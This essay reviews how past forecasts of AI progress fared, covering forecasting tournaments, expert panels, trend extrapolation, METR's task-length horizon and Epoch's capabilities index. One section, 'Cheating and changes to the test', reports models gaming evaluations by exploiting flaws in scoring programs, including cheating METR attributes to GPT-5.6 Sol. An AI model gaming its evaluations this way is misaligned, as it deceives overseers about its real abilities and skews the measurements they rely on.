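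The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing of the deadline does not explain the errors in the later forecasts. Hypermind's participants had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, but by June 2023 the best score was already 69.6%.

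These forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid a well-regarded forecasting team, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, and the team had given only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50%.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the second round and reviewed the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated MMLU, but both results were well within his range. Metaculus forecasters did a little better than him. Hypermind forecasters did badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%. He ranked Metaculus and himself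 roughly equal, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

One of the competitors drew up this ranking from two benchmarks. The tournament had also asked about 2024 instead of 2023. The real 2024 scores did not exist yet, so Steinhardt judged its participants against a newer Metaculus forecast.

Sarma and colleagues read the two rounds as showing that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, but the evidence for this is thin. Steinhardt based his low opinion of the experts in 2022 on informal hallway conversations, while in 2023 he judged written forecasts, with small prizes, from people who had chosen to take part. He thinks the extra effort and self-selection probably explain much of the difference.

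The rules mattered here too. The paper that reported the 69.6% result included another method that improved performance by about 10%, but that method used training data the rules did not allow. The rules also banned calculators. In August 2023, after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code, which made it a different test.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

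In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants made forecasts and then tried to persuade those who disagreed with them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. For the four AI results below, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts had assigned the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters had.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
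|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Part of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. Minerva came out at about the time the first forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts heard about it in time. The superforecasters' first forecasts gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the tournament's final stage.

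Another possibility is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. On climate technology, this made them less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. Two fields are too few to show a general pattern, but the experts' success on AI is weaker evidence of forecasting skill if they would have been optimistic anyway. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

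The tournament's organisers also hoped that short-term accuracy would help them decide whose views on long-term risks to trust. So far it hasn't, because participants who did well on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than those who did badly. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

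### A group that got 2025 mostly right

The website AI Digest ran a less formal survey about what AI would achieve in 2025. It recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

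| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
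| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. The SWE-bench forecast was too high and probably close to unreachable, since the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

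Participants underestimated revenue by the largest proportion. This was partly because the question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included out-of-date numbers for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants said they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have removed only a small part of the error.

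### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts from the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, of whom 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

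For most questions about quantities, panellists give the three values that they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. In 2025, for example, the median expert saw a 50% chance that generative AI would assist with at least 18% of American work hours in 2030, and a 75% chance that it would assist with at least 9%. Panellists also explain their reasoning. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

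Most of LEAP's target dates are still in the future, but AI has already reached some values the panel expected later. The table combines the institute's figures with results reported by Todd, who sits on the panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts); 50% (public) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
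| 80% task-length horizon | By the end of 2026, 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3 hours (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The clearest miss is FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, but it did so about four years earlier. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI Digest's participants had forecast 40% for a date one year earlier, and they were right. The information needed for a better forecast was therefore available before LEAP began.

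The programming result is harder to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the benchmark's problems from the third quarter of 2025. The result came after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. A reader commented on the article that the set has 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025 but does not say there which problems it covers. Solving eight of the 15 would give 53%, so he may be using a better result on the same set, though this is a guess.

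Either score is well above the 14% that experts forecast for 2026, which is about two problems out of 15. But with so few problems, a system that typically solves a third of them will often score 12 percentage points higher or lower by chance. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the institute has said that the question will resolve at no less than 33% even if scores on newer sets are lower. Forecasters had to predict the best of several noisy results, which tends to be higher than any one system's typical score.

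The 80% measure of the task-length horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it doubled before the survey closed, when METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates this to April instead of May. The result exceeded the public's forecast but was slightly below those of the experts and superforecasters, which had more than seven months left to run. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts will almost certainly prove too low, though some panellists answered before they could have seen the Mythos result.

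### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd ranked groups of forecasters by how well they had predicted 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Mostly, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and he thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

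A delay of up to three times the predicted period is more than a slight error for someone who has to plan around it. Many of the leaders' statements are also too vague to score. In December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but he gave no test for this. In spring 2026 the LEAP experts' median date for AGI was 2050, so they clearly didn't think anything similar had happened by then.

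The order of the other groups has better support, since both Steinhardt's ranking and the 2022 tournament put AI experts ahead of superforecasters. In LEAP's April and May 2026 answers, however, the median superforecaster expected the 80% task-length horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. Superforecasters will therefore not necessarily always expect slower progress than experts.

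By Todd's own count, three of his five LEAP forecasts had ranges that included the result, and two were much too low. Five questions are too few to show much about his forecasting. If his ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP often requests, about half the results should fall inside them, so three out of five is consistent with good calibration. Two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance. The results are also correlated, because better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue. If the correlation were 0.3, five questions would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

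He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and evidence that progress was faster than he expected helps to vindicate him. When he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, people accused him of believing company hype. But he reports some embarrassing misses, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and finding something new.

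Todd gives two other reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that a score of 10% will next rise to 20%, whereas he might have expected 12%. This pattern can hold only while scores are low, because a score of 60% cannot double.

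A forecaster outside the panel offers some support. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the 50% task-length horizon already looked too low. The author then decided that another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had failed, but found on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous.

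### Forecasts that were too fast

Several other forecasts expected too much change or expected it too soon. AI Digest's participants expected public concern about technology to reach three times its actual level. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicts developments for the next 12 months and later grades its predictions. Its *Predictions* reports success rates of 44% for hardware and 38% each for geopolitics and investment, and many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2018 it predicted that Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, which had happened by 2022 but not within the year. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also premature.

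For these predictions to come true, governments, investors or the public had to act, while a benchmark score depends mostly on what a few laboratories can build. This may be why forecasters expected those actions too early and benchmark gains too late, but nobody has tested this explanation on a large set of questions.

Forecasts of small economic effects have been accurate so far. Most forecasters did not expect AI to have changed total output or employment much by autumn 2026, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. They deserve only modest credit, because the "no change" rule would also have been right. LEAP's more demanding economic forecasts can't be checked for years. One is that white-collar employment in the United States will grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continue.

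A forecast of AI use at work can be too low even when it overestimates growth. Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the true figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey had shown panellists an estimate of 2% for November 2024, which the researchers who produced it later revised to about 4.1%. Panellists who forecast 4% were therefore predicting that use would double in about a year. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by only about 40%, so the panellists overestimated growth, and their forecast was too low mainly because their starting point was wrong.

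### When a share of votes became a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would compress years of research into days or weeks and develop new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The first version of the paper reported this as a 23% chance, although the question had not asked how likely each scenario was.

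Readers objected that the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a boom so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, the average share each expects. But the first gives no chance to a future in which most of the panel chooses "rapid".

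One author defended the design, saying that asking about votes lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. In early December 2025 the institute nevertheless changed the wording, and the paper now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute had also agreed to make clear that panellists were choosing the closest match. Even the slow scenario was ambitious, with AI able to handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists who expected less progress than that still had to choose it.

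The panel's AGI question, asked in spring 2026, also relies on a future vote but avoids the confusion because its outcome is yes or no. Respondents estimated the probability that *more than half* of panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. An AI system qualifies if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

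The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The median dates, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assume that it happens. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their 75% point, which also assumes that AGI arrives, is 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

By contrast, half of AI Digest's participants expected HLMI by 2030, even though HLMI is a harder standard in that it includes physical work. Their accuracy about 2025 does not show that they are right about 2030. Epoch AI points out that people who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about HLMI if they differ on how much they can infer from those scores about the remaining work.

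## Extending measured trends

Early in 2025, Todd saw an older rate of AI progress and a newer, faster one, and did not know which to extend. Anyone who forecasts from a trend faces some version of this problem. Extending trends still deserves attention because it takes little effort, other people can repeat it, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat it. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly on the costs of industrial products, where some records cover several decades.

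### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now apply the name Moore's law to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) · e^(*μt*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the cost of one unit after *t* years, and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. For solar panels *μ* has been about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year.

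Theodore Wright proposed an alternative in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on how much people have made and not on the date:

*p* = *B* · *x*^(−*w*)

In this formula, *x* is the total number of units ever produced, *B* is a constant, and *w* measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so with a *w* of 0.43, every doubling makes the product 26% cheaper.

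If Wright's law is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it, whereas under Moore's law it can only wait for the price to fall. But past data rarely show which law is right. If total production doubles every three years, a 26% fall per doubling and a 26% fall every three years give the same forecast. When total production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *μ* = −*wg*.

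Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, which ranged from beer to transistors. They backtested six laws for forecasting costs. For each year in a technology's record, they fitted the laws to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that they left it out of the final comparison.

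Agreement between the two laws is little reason to trust a forecast, because when one makes a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

Most trend lines for AI resemble Moore's law because they plot ability against models' release dates. If companies stopped increasing the computing power they use, a law based on effort would predict slower progress, but a line based on dates would predict the same pace as before. Data from years when spending grew steadily can't show which forecast is right.

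### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Nagy and colleagues measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They found that the square root of this error grows by about 0.025 for each additional year a forecast looks ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from solar panels on homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The likely error was therefore a factor of two for 2020 and a factor of about five for 2030.

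Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by the trend *μ* plus a random shock, and that the effects of shocks last. Their forecasting method takes the latest cost and extends the average change over the last *m* years. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

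[(*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3)] · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

in units of *K*², where *K* is the technology's volatility, the typical size of its yearly shocks.

The *τ* inside the second bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate and would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The *τ*²/*m* comes from errors in the estimated slope of the trend. These cause a forecast error proportional to *τ*, so the squared error grows with *τ*², but a longer record (a larger *m*) makes the slope estimate more accurate. The fraction at the front is needed because *K* has to be estimated from the same few years. It is 2 when *m* is 5 and close to 1 when *m* is large.

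The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of *K*.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Solar panels had a *K* of 0.15. With the shorter record, a typical ten-year error would therefore be 7.7 × 0.15 = 1.16, so the forecast cost would be wrong by a factor of e^1.16, or about 3.2. With the longer record, it would be wrong by a factor of 1.9.

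Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it, so a forecaster with five years of data can mistake a run of such years for the trend. Once they allowed for this, their model matched the errors well. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 years, beyond which there were too few technologies for a proper test.

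Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. This makes the method look better than it is, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave out nuclear power.

Errors in trend forecasts are no more consistent in direction than errors in expert forecasts. At horizons beyond about 11 years, real costs fell slightly more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's method forecast, but Meng and colleagues found that trend models had underestimated progress in energy technologies.

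Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, so the method's forecasts may be less accurate for AI. The fastest-improving technology in their data was DNA sequencing, which became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. Even on the slower of METR's measured trends, the length of task that AI systems can complete has grown more than threefold a year.

### How METR measures the task-length horizon

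AI ability has no natural unit like a kilowatt-hour, so researchers have to construct one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed using the time people need to complete a task.

METR starts with self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

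For each model METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. One way to write it is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The 50% task-length horizon is *h*, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *b* is about 0.85, and the curve gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and just under a third on a forty-hour task.

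Time horizons are averages over tasks that differ a lot. Among tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR still found that how long a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

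### One target, two dates

METR found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days for models released from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

Suppose the best system has a horizon of four hours, and someone wants to know when AI will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 42 times longer, which takes log₂ 42 = 5.4 doublings. These would take 16 months if each doubling takes 89 days, or three years if each takes 207 days.

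Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used more past data, which favours the longer record. In AI, however, the recent trend has so far been the better guide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. From there, the 207-day trend reaches about 6 hours by September 2026, and the 89-day trend reaches about 76 hours. GPT-6 Astra came out that month. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled about every 105 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

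This comparison is rough because the two models' figures come from different sets of tasks. It also favours the faster trend, which METR calculated partly from models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But someone who extended the six-year trend in early 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of about six after 18 months.

The estimate for Astra is based on METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The report uses much longer tasks than before, and Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes two more doublings, so on this trend AI would reach the month-long task around April 2027. On the 207-day trend, it would get there towards the end of that year. The choice between trends matters less than it did when the starting point was four hours, because the target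 is closer.

Reaching 167 hours would not mean that AI could do every month-long task. For the new report, METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Inside OpenAI, agents completed only an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

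### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

A single benchmark can't separate models that all score close to zero, or close to 100%. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gets round this with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a single ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score is then

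*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce the known scores. Models scored on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. For example, if an old model and a middling one have scores on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have scores on a hard test, the old and new models can be compared through the middling one. This works even if the old model would score nothing on the hard test and the new one would get everything right on the easy test.

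The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two.

The formula also helps to explain why people misjudge benchmark scores. If a series of models improves in equal steps of ability, with *a*(*C* − *D*) rising by 1 each time from −4, their scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A forecaster who sees the first three scores and adds another seven points will predict 19% for the fourth, and will be further off for the fifth. Someone who assumes that scores will keep more than doubling will be about right for the fourth but far too high after that. Scores on a curve like this rise fastest in the middle, which may help explain why FrontierMath surprised most LEAP panellists.

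According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8 before. A later estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI.

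Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that each doubling of METR's 80% task-length horizon has come with a gain of about five ECI points. At that ratio, 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling every four months, and 8 points a year to a doubling every seven and a half months. These doubling times are surprisingly close to METR's recent and long-run trends, respectively.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on the same kinds of work. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure and could have missed a change.

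A deeper objection to any claim that AI is improving at a constant or rising rate is that nobody knows whether ten ECI points near the top of the scale represent as large an improvement as ten near the bottom. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that every measure of AI ability has this problem. Epoch AI's "90% faster" depends on the shape of the curve it assumes, and another curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The objection has less force against a forecast that AI will reach a particular ECI score by 2028, because that forecast can be checked whatever the points mean. It matters a great deal when someone uses the score to predict AI's effects on science or employment.

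### Tests on models left out of the fit

A curve that fits old scores well can still forecast badly, as the combined cost law did. Forecasters can test for this by fitting the curve only to older models and checking how well it predicts the newest ones.

In 2024, David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, used language models trained with less computation to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points, which was still better than chance.

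Averages are easier to predict because the surprises on separate tasks partly cancel out. An index like the ECI should therefore be easier to forecast than any one benchmark. But a breakthrough is usually tied to a specific milestone, such as a particular theorem or kind of experiment, which is more like Owen's individual tasks. Owen also assumed that the forecaster knew how much computation a model had used, whereas someone forecasting for 2030 has to predict that too.

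In 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 language models. They then used a two-step method that predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. The method predicted a best score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the beginning of 2026, which was about six percentage points too high. AI Digest's participants made almost the same forecast.

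Trend methods have looked better on computer hardware. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the forecast ranges. But the study had 44 years of data for a four-year forecast, and wide enough ranges would contain almost anything. AI forecasters often have only a couple of years of data to forecast the next decade.

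### Running out of long tasks

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if its tests include tasks that the model fails. Otherwise METR can tell that the horizon is long, but not how long. In its January 2026 update, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its next progress report, in February, described the new set as "nearly saturated", and METR (2026) was already calling for longer tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

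The resulting uncertainty is very large. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration early in 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. The longer tasks in METR's November report should help, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR would have to pay someone for a month to time them on one 167-hour task, and it would need to time several people to get an average.

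Errors in the human times also affect the results. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis accounting for these errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply all the horizons by the same number.

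The forecast date depends on the height of the trend line as well as its slope. Shifting the line by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves the date of the month-long task by three and a half months on the 89-day trend and by eight months on the 207-day trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might also change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, its times for long tasks are too short relative to those for other tasks, and the true horizon has been growing faster than METR reports.

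Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph is almost worthless as evidence about AI's effects on work, because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used artificial tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work, since they involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the group's size and makeup matter little for the doubling time. The objection to the tasks is harder to answer, because measuring the trend more precisely on tidy tasks would not show whether it holds for real work.

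### Cheating and changes to the test

Some models cheat by getting a passing mark without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software and human reviewers to find cheating in its results, and corrects the scores. The corrections can matter a lot on long tasks, where a few runs may determine the estimate. In June 2026 METR reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider its horizon figures for the model robust. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, undetected cheating will make the trend look steeper than it is.

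A model's score can also change when the model has not. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. METR had altered the tasks and switched to different software for running them, so the 56% increase is not evidence of progress, though it equals more than four months of growth on the 207-day trend. Combining old figures for early models with new figures for later ones would have shown a false acceleration, which METR avoided by re-estimating 14 models with the new set-up. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is only a third of a doubling and would lengthen the 89-day estimate by a few days.

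### Noticing that the slope has changed

Trend extension fails most badly when the trend changes, and confirming a change usually takes a long time. If the doubling time suddenly fell from 207 days to 89, the new trend line would be only twice as high as the old one after five months, and five times as high after a year. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate, so a single measurement that imprecise would barely distinguish the two lines a year after the change.

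Forecasters can react sooner by using only recent models, but then the *τ*²/*m* term in Farmer and Lafond's formula becomes large, and a few months of fast progress can be mistaken for a lasting change in the trend. No window length avoids both this mistake and the mistake of reacting late. In practice, forecasters have been slow to recognize changes. Epoch AI dated the faster growth of the ECI to April 2024 using data through December 2025.

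METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is another example. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, had been growing at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so there is little doubt that growth sped up, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The estimate became public thirteen months after the change.

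Outsiders also had less data than the company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models pointed to a steeper slope. The two readings give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for 2028, because a single jump brings all later dates forward equally, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more.

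## Models and scenarios of the path to advanced AI

A trend line shows how fast AI is improving but not how much improvement human-level AI would require. Some forecasters build models that estimate this requirement and calculate when companies will meet it. Others write scenarios, which describe one possible future step by step. The final dates in the best-known models and scenarios haven't arrived, but enough time has passed to check many of the numbers that went into them.

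### How Biological Anchors works

In the 1980s and 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* transformative AI (TAI). TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

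Her unit was the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. The first step was to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used six rough comparisons with biology, called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain does between birth and the age of 32.
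- The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a network that computes about as fast as a brain, and estimate its training data from the behaviour of existing networks. They differ in how much experience the system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, from about a second to about 30 years.
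- The genome anchor also assumes a network as fast as a brain, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

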